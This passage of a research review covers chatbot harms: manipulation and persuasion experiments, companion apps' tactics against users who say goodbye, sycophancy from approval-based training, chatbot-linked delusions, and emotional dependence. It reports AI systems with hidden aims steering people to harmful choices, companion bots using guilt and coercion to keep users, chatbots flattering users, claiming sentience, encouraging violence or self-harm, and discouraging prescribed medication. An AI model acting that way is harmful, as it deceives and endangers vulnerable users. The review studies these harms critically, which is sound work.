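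The results also varied by country, with India differing from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, participants in India were more willing to act, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less.

An earlier and much smaller experiment also found that manipulative techniques add little to the effect of a hidden goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to choose between options in imaginary situations, such as buying a product or handling a personal conflict. One option was best and three were harmful. Each participant talked to a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, or an assistant with that kind of aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

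In financial decisions, people moved towards a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the assistant had only the hidden aim, 59.6% when the tactics were added, and 28.3% when the assistant was neutral (the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant). In emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8% respectively. More than three-quarters of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful.

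This suggests the goal a company gives its chatbot may matter more than the chatbot's style. A filter that removed every guilt trip would do little to stop an assistant from recommending the wrong product in a friendly, reasonable tone.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps often have a simpler goal, which is to keep the user in the conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app and sorted the 1,200 replies by hand. Six tactics turned up:

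- Premature exit, which suggests that the user is leaving too soon (34.2% of the manipulative replies).
- Emotional neglect, which implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot (21.1%).
- Pressure to respond, usually through questions that demand an answer (19.8%).
- Fear of missing out, which hints at something worth staying for (15.5%).
- Physical or coercive restraint, as when the chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm (13.4%).
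- Ignoring the goodbye altogether (3.2%).

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average across these five is 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave, but six apps are too few to establish that the profit motive explains the other five apps' behaviour, since the apps also differ in other ways. Chai carried advertising and still used the tactics far less than PolyBuzz. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the messages came from training, prompts or an unplanned side effect. On apps full of fictional characters, a few of the messages may just be in character.

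To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 adults chat with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, chosen at random, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the neutral farewell, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed 16 seconds. All five tactics kept them longer. The strongest was fear of missing out ("Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."), after which people sent 3.60 messages on average and stayed 98 seconds, about 80 seconds longer than after the neutral farewell. The paper's summary reports this as "up to 14×", a ratio that looks large because the comparison group sent almost no messages.

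Curiosity explained much of the effect of the missing-out message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 people who wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the missing-out message was equally effective after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it doesn't need an established relationship.

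In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and judged the company behind it. Coercive and needy messages made readers more inclined to drop the app and warn others about it. The missing-out message had neither effect, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. The tactic that kept people on the app longest was therefore among the least likely to drive customers away, so complaints and cancellations may do little to discourage companies from using it.

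"One more thing" is a debatable example of manipulation, since friends often say it and usually do have something to add. It fits the definition best when the chatbot has nothing to add and the hint is there only because it delays people who have decided to leave.

### When chatbots persuade with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Guilt and teasing played little part. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Reframing an issue in moral terms did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

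In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models talk with voters and argue for one of the leading candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland. These conversations shifted voters' preferences more than video advertisements typically do. The models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence, and participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

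This looks like rational persuasion, but some of the claims were false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

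Volume also gave AI its advantage over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with professional fundraisers and elite debaters, four of them world champions, and found the models more persuasive. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

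Participants could hardly tell good information from bad. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more arguments persuade better. A longer list is more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, which would be compatible with rational persuasion. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The method would then exploit a mental shortcut and begin to look like manipulation, even if every claim were true. The experiments can't show which explanation is right.

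### From a manipulative message to an injured person

The case that chatbot manipulation harms people rests on four claims:

1. Chatbots produce manipulative messages.
2. Those messages change what people believe or do.
3. The change leaves people worse off.
4. This happens in ordinary use, and not just in experiments.

The evidence for the first claim is good. The farewells came from apps that anyone could download, and Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues even without an instruction to do so, although it did have a goal to pursue. Akbulut and colleagues found such cues in just 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model's only task was to help someone reach a decision, so an assistant with no goal beyond helping may rarely manipulate anyone.

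The farewell experiments give the cleanest evidence for the second claim, because only the final message differed between the groups. The evidence on beliefs is less direct. One-sided conversations clearly change people's minds, but DeepMind's results leave it unclear how much the manipulative cues contribute. Changes in opinion also can't be used to measure changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations increased the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but that the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got people to act.

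Most of these effects also fade. About a month after Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the initial change remained, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third remained after a similar period. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up on participants in the contest with human experts, where an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. In their fundraising experiment, the model at first drew far larger donations than the professionals, but they detected no effect after four and a half months.

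*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, but with only about 50 participants, it provides limited evidence. All of this evidence concerns persuasion in general, and the effects of guilt or false urgency might last longer or disappear sooner.

The third claim has the weakest support. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study chose worse options, but only in imaginary situations. In DeepMind's experiments people risked about a dollar, and in the farewell study they lost about a minute. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics cause psychological harm over time. The evidence is limited largely because, as with suicide, no ethics board would approve a trial that could provide it.

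Sabour and colleagues also screened out volunteers whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This was right, but it means that their trial provides little evidence about the people most at risk. The lack of proven injuries in such trials is therefore weak evidence that manipulation is safe. It is also hard to show "significant harm", as the AI Act uses the term, from experiments whose designers had a duty to prevent it. Someone who thinks process harm is wrong in itself doesn't need the third claim, but a court would probably need it to award damages.

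The best test so far in ordinary use is somewhat reassuring. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, the assistant began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

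The main difficulty was finding occasions to bring up basic income. The assistant raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to influence never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because even the users who did receive the argument shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Passing remarks in a conversation about something else are probably not very persuasive. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the unmodified version and were less keen to go on using it.

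Velez and colleagues tested one political issue and one restrained set of instructions on people who knew they were in a study. A company could use more forceful instructions, though the influence would then be easier to catch. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where they were easy to notice.

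Personal advice is different, because the user raises the subject. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a national trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one conversation. In the paper's own experiment, which tested a warning tool on 150 people, 80% did not flag a single manipulative reply. Participants who received no warnings accepted 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. The experiment had no group with an honest chatbot, so nobody knows how many of those recommendations they would have accepted anyway.

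A companion app can try to delay a user's departure whenever the user says goodbye, whatever the topic of conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of some very long ones. If people on the five apps that used the tactics say goodbye about as often, and the apps answer them as they answered the simulated user, roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations would contain an attempt to make the user stay. This estimate is rough because the logs came from other chatbots, but it is higher than the rate Velez and colleagues achieved when they tried to manipulate people.

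## Sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions

A sycophantic chatbot goes along with the user's own ideas, unlike the chatbots in the manipulation experiments, which were meant to steer people towards a particular choice, such as a fund. This is usually harmless, and may even help when the user has a good idea. It becomes dangerous when the user believes that strangers are watching them, or that only they can save the world.

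### How training on approval produces flattery

After pre-training, a developer adjusts the model in several steps, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out:

1. The model learns from a broad set of ideal replies, written by people or by existing models.
2. It receives prompts and writes its own replies.
3. Reward signals score each reply. They cover whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it.
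4. The developer adjusts the model towards the replies that scored highly.

Training a chatbot on user ratings can teach it to flatter people even if nobody wants flattery. A thumbs-up records that a reply pleased someone. People who ask ChatGPT whether their new theory of gravity is sound usually can't check the answer, but they know whether they enjoyed reading it. If enough of them give praise a thumbs-up, the model learns to give more of it.

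How much a model learns to praise users depends on the weight its training gives to accuracy and to user approval. Suppose, with invented figures, that a candid reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total and approval for the rest, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.62. If the developer adds more user feedback and accuracy falls to 40% of the total, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66.

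*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a review by Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), cites research in which popular models validated users 50% more than people did. It adds that models can make this worse by inventing evidence for a user's mistaken belief.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

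Users soon complained about the flattery, and some replies encouraged harmful behaviour. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a test reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

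By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, OpenAI said more fully that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new ratings signal probably added to the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment and described no test that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

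OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem partly because none of the checks that could stop a release tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of trial users liked it. Their approval could hardly have revealed the problem, since a model that flatters people too much will do well in any trial that measures whether people are pleased. The company has since promised to let personality faults block a release even when such trials go well.

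The withdrawn version was available for less than a week, so it can't explain conversations that went wrong over several months. Many of those took place with other versions of GPT-4o, including the one that OpenAI restored.

### Delusion, psychosis and "AI psychosis"

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) follows the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in defining a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't yield to contrary evidence. An amateur who wrongly thinks they have discovered a new branch of mathematics is mistaken, not deluded, if they drop the idea when a mathematician shows them the error. If they instead decide that the mathematician must be part of a cover-up, their belief may well be a delusion.

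Psychosis is a broader syndrome in which a person loses touch with reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that aren't there). People with psychosis often also withdraw from others and lose motivation. It occurs in schizophrenia and severe mania, and after taking some drugs.

"AI psychosis" is a media label that some clinicians have adopted. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that it matches no existing diagnosis, and that the reported cases involve delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking. The label covers people with different problems. Tong and colleagues list a psychotic illness that happens to have AI as its theme, a psychosis brought on by AI-related stress in a vulnerable person, a mood disorder with AI-themed delusions, and an exaggerated idea that a chatbot has encouraged but that falls short of psychosis. A doctor therefore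 can't tell from the label what to treat, or even whether the patient is psychotic.

### Four roles for the chatbot

A more useful question is what the chatbot contributed. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, and two colleagues have proposed four possible roles, which he explains in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). The last column of the table shows what each role implies about the same person without a chatbot.

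| Role | What the chatbot does | Example | Without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them | A healthy person becomes delusional after weeks of intense conversation | The person would probably have stayed well |
| Amplifier | Makes existing symptoms worse | A patient who was managing an illness begins an all-night romance with a chatbot, sleeps less and sees fewer people | The illness would have been milder |
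| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user and encourages risky acts | A chatbot supports the plan of a man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 | The idea might have stayed an idea |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | Someone developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers | The illness would probably have come anyway, with another theme |

The roles can overlap, since a chatbot may encourage a person who also believes it is divine. Headlines about AI psychosis usually imply that the chatbot was a catalyst, which is the hardest role to prove because it requires knowing that the person would otherwise have stayed well. Torous thinks such cases are very rare and that the other three roles are more common.

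A chatbot could do serious harm by reinforcing beliefs a user already holds, even if it introduces no new ones. Many people live comfortably with odd beliefs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that a belief becomes a clinical problem mostly through how firmly a person holds it, how much it occupies them and how much it distresses them. A chatbot that will discuss the belief at any hour, and responds to it with enthusiasm, could plausibly make the person more convinced of it and more preoccupied with it.

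### Nineteen people's conversations

The 391,562 messages behind DelusionEval come from an earlier study by Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The logs came from nineteen users or, in some cases, their relatives. Many participants came through a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and some had already told their stories to journalists. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o.

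The team read the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as a declaration of love or a plan to hurt someone. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check every message against the codes.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. (The figure is more than 70% in the paper's chart, which averages across participants.) But the category is very broad and includes restating what the user has just said, which happened in 36.3% of messages and which a good therapist also does. More worryingly, 37.5% of messages attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. In one, the chatbot told a user that their latest thought was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

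The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and in all but one of the logs. Every user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. One user came to believe that they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another cited articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence against the chatbot's claims, but the chatbot dismissed the evidence. A third started by writing fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a living version of one of the characters.

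Claims of sentience often accompanied affection. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who would have talked longer anyway may have been more likely to become romantic.

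The chatbots handled statements about suicide better than statements about violence. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, but it encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which looks like a mix-up of the two figures.) One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

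These figures cannot be applied to ordinary users. People volunteered because they had been harmed, and the team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so delusions were certain to appear in all 19 cases. The study also had no comparison logs from similar users who were not harmed. Moore and colleagues warn against using their codes to identify delusional conversations, because several of the coded behaviours also occur in harmless ones.

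Two of the 19 people supplied nearly half of all the messages (31% and 17%), so the pooled percentages are a poor average of the group. Gemini also seems to have applied the codes too freely. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, it found a match in 49, while a majority of human raters found one in only 25. The true rates of sycophancy and claimed sentience may therefore be lower. The counts of suicidal and violent messages from users are more reliable, because two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged in those categories.

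Despite these problems, the logs show that the users did not imagine the encouragement. They also record the order of events, which makes it possible to examine whether the user or the chatbot was leading.

### Does the user or the chatbot keep a delusion going?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, several of the same researchers used these 19 people's logs to build a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional too, with an effect that fades every turn. They estimated this effect separately from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party to its own later messages.

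The half-life in the table is the number of turns it takes a message to lose half its influence. The last column converts the average influence accumulated at any point in the conversation into a multiple of the odds.

| Path of influence | Immediate strength | Half-life in turns | Average multiple of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
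| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. By far the largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had called a user a prophet, it tended to keep treating this as settled. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, this influence alone raised the odds of a delusional statement more than sevenfold.

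If this is right, sycophancy is only part of the problem. A model could become much less sycophantic and still reinforce a delusion, because it treats its earlier replies as facts to stay consistent with. Consistency is normally desirable, and developers are working to increase it.

The team compared the full model with one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and the full model fitted the logs significantly better. With some 390,000 messages, though, even a slight influence would be statistically significant. The method also shows only that one thing regularly came before another. If a conversation turns to telepathy, both parties will make odd statements for as long as the topic lasts, and the model may count some of this as influence. The researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

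### What psychiatric records contain

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched hospital records rather than conversations to find out how often patients become ill in this way. Of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026, 73 had both notes that mentioned AI and a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

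According to the notes, chatbot use worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of everyone who received care. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used AI in unremarkable ways, such as looking up recipes.

The team then sorted the 28 cases of worsened psychosis by which of Torous's four roles the chatbot had played. It was an amplifier in 18, an object in six and a catalyst in three, and one case fitted none. The raters never classed the chatbot as a co-author, perhaps because a doctor's note rarely includes enough of a conversation to show the patient and the chatbot developing a story together.

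Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 unremarkable users. At least 14 of the people in a first episode had a history of psychiatric medication, since 25 of the 28 did, so many had probably been unwell before. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. Psychiatrists may also question new patients more closely about recent changes in their lives, and so hear about chatbots more often.

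OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt rate "converges with" this estimate, but the two figures measure different things, so any match between them would be a coincidence. The Vanderbilt rate is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose clinicians had learned about the chatbot, written it down and linked it to worsening psychosis. OpenAI's is the share of all users in a single week whose messages show warning signs in an automated analysis, whether or not the chatbot contributed to those signs.

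The timing of the cases is also weak evidence that GPT-4o was to blame. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 after OpenAI released the model in May 2024, but about 57% of the study period came after the release, so an even spread would already put 16 cases there. More people were also using chatbots by then. If the average number of users was four times higher after the release than before it (a hypothetical but plausible figure), a constant risk per user would produce about 24 cases after the release, the number observed. Only 15 of the 28 patients named ChatGPT as the product they used, and some of those may have been using a later model. Bergson and colleagues mention GPT-4o's known sycophancy as a possible factor but accept that their study can't establish a cause.

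*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, covering September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and in 38 of these cases two researchers agreed that chatbot use might have done harm. Eleven cases involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

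Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls these cases the tip of the iceberg in Aarhus University's *New research*, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. He also thinks cases rose over time partly because staff became more aware of the technology, which could also be true at Vanderbilt. Both studies probably miss many cases, but they may also include some in which the chatbot made no difference, because clinicians recorded their suspicions without testing them.

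### Two patients

Case reports cover far fewer people in more detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He spent much of that week talking to GPT-4o, and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

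He later gave his doctors a transcript. ChatGPT had offered some sensible advice, telling him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it wrote, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." Once he was in hospital, it suggested that other people were mistaking a spiritual experience for a mental health crisis. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed. He refused the drug and cited the chatbot's advice.

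Doctors detained him under mental health law and banned ChatGPT as part of his care plan. He improved over two weeks, but he was also sleeping, taking olanzapine and staying off other drugs, so the effect of the ban can't be isolated. Shah and Morrin consider those other drugs a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot. The patient later wrote that psychosis had made him vulnerable and that technology had amplified the vulnerability. When he gave the same prompt to a different language model, he got a suggestion to speak to a doctor or another health professional.

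The other patient, a 19-year-old man, was already psychotic before his chatbot use became heavy. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports that he believed online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks into treatment he had improved little and was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

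Noah's doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill. They also avoided arguing about whether he was right, and helped him limit his use of the chatbot. His delusions weakened over about three months. The doctors think the chatbot probably contributed to the failure of the first treatment, though people with psychosis often stop taking medication because they don't believe they are ill.

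In both cases the chatbot's effect on treatment is easier to trace than its effect on the delusion. Nobody can say how grandiose the first man would have been without ChatGPT, but it advised him in writing against a particular drug, and he cited that advice when he refused the drug. Even a chatbot that never causes psychosis could prolong it by discouraging treatment.

### The case for scepticism

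People have long built delusions from the technology around them. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires. Later patients believed they were receiving secret messages from the radio, then the television, then the internet. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) regard chatbots as the latest of these technologies and see the underlying illness as the same in each case.

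Psychiatrists have not reported the surge in patients that news coverage might suggest. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the wave of cases he had expected in his clinic never came. He cautions that press reports often leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia. Even when a chatbot seems to have triggered the symptoms, the person has often been staying up all night and avoiding other people, which can trigger psychosis in someone genetically predisposed to it, with or without a chatbot.

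The illness may also drive the chatbot use. People who are becoming manic sleep little, talk a lot and have plans to share while their friends are asleep, and paranoia can make someone stop trusting friends, so both groups have reasons to turn to a chatbot. A relative who later reads thousands of messages could easily conclude that the chatting caused the illness when it was a symptom. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that chatbots and vulnerable users reinforce each other, but they consider it equally plausible that the illness drives the use.

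These arguments are strong against the claim that chatbots commonly make healthy people psychotic, but weaker against the claim that they make delusions worse. A doctor can truthfully tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them. The British patient's doctors could not say that about ChatGPT, which had told him that he might be at the frontier of human consciousness. Carlbring and Andersson themselves accept that interactivity may change the risk, because a chatbot, unlike a book or film, can join in with a delusion. An illness that makes people talk to chatbots more would also expose them to more of this encouragement, which could then worsen the illness.

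### How to separate the two directions

More case reports can't settle whether chatbots contribute to delusions, because they begin after the person has fallen ill. Petrova reports that Østergaard wants detailed interviews with patients and controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behaviour affects their symptoms. Trying to provoke delusions in an experiment would be unethical, but researchers could ethically test ways to prevent them.

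Companies already give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update. A company with a promising safeguard against reinforcing delusions could give it to a random half of consenting adult users straight away and to the other half a few months later. Illness can't affect which half a person is in. The company could track symptoms through regular questionnaires and medical records that participants had agreed to share. If the protected half then had fewer or milder symptoms, the chatbot's behaviour must have been contributing to them. Nobody would receive a more sycophantic chatbot than they would have had anyway.

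Psychotic episodes are uncommon, so the trial would need a very large number of people, or would have to rely on earlier signs such as lost sleep and growing conviction. It would also compare two chatbots, rather than using a chatbot with not using one.

To test whether psychosis drives chatbot use, researchers would have to follow people at high risk of it from before they became heavy users, and record their sleep, symptoms and hours of chatting every day. If sleeplessness and suspicion usually appeared before the chatting increased, the illness would probably be driving the use. The opposite order would be harder to interpret, because a bereavement or a lost job can lead someone to use a chatbot more and then make them ill soon afterwards.

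## Emotional dependence and handing over decisions

Few chatbot users become delusional, but many enjoy the conversations, and some come to feel that they need them. Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone who keeps cancelling dinner with their sister to go on talking to a chatbot, and panics on reaching the message limit, fits this definition. Heavy use alone doesn't, since a novelist may spend four hours a day editing with ChatGPT. Nor does fondness, because someone can look forward to an evening chat with Replika and still see their friends. A programmer who gets nothing done during an outage is relying on a tool, as an accountant relies on spreadsheets.

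A person can also hand decisions to a chatbot without feeling anything for it. Someone thinking of leaving a job does this if they let the chatbot decide whether they should leave, or if they send a resignation letter it wrote without considering whether to resign. Someone who only asks it for the arguments for and against leaving is taking advice.

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums about harm from AI and found that the most common theme was difficulty controlling one's use. One of the forums is for people who feel addicted to chatbots, so the posts poorly represent chatbot users in general. They also can't show whether people's troubles began before or after they started using chatbots. A participant quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding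 in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else", but may have been lonely long before starting to use it.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. About 109 people finished in each of the nine resulting groups.

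Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The dependence scale covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The scale covers less than the definition above, because a high score doesn't show that the attachment has harmed the person.

By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so there was no control group to show whether chatbot use caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

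The comparisons between groups are better evidence. People who used either of the two voices ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People given personal topics ended up lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. All these differences were small, and they hold only after adjusting for how long people talked each day.

Adjusting for time spent is a problem because the voices themselves made people talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, against 4.4 with text). If longer conversations make people dependent, an analysis that holds time constant would leave out this part of voice's effect and make voice look safer than it is. The advantages of voice also faded among the people who used it most.

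The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much extra time to spend. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, although the analysis accounted for how lonely participants were at the start. The study also included few heavy users. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour.

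In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion study led by OpenAI, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to detect signs of loneliness, affection or dependence in more than 3 million real conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Among the top tenth of these users for each classifier, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in over half of their conversations.

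Over three months, most heavy users had emotional conversations with ChatGPT less often or about as often as before, but a minority had them more and more often. An average over all users would hide this minority. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the increase was caused by ChatGPT or by something in these users' lives, such as a divorce. In their survey of 4,076 users, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

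### Making the chatbot warmer

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly varied a chatbot's manner to test whether it creates attachment. The 2,028 participants, all British adults, talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions by adjusting the numbers inside Llama 3.1, an openly available model. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship, while the coldest was formal and avoided building one.

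On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher for sadness when conversations ended than people who used the relationship-avoiding ones. They also scored about 10 points higher for feeling understood and nearly 6 points higher for wanting AI companionship in future. People were assigned to versions at random, so the chatbot's manner caused these differences in attachment.

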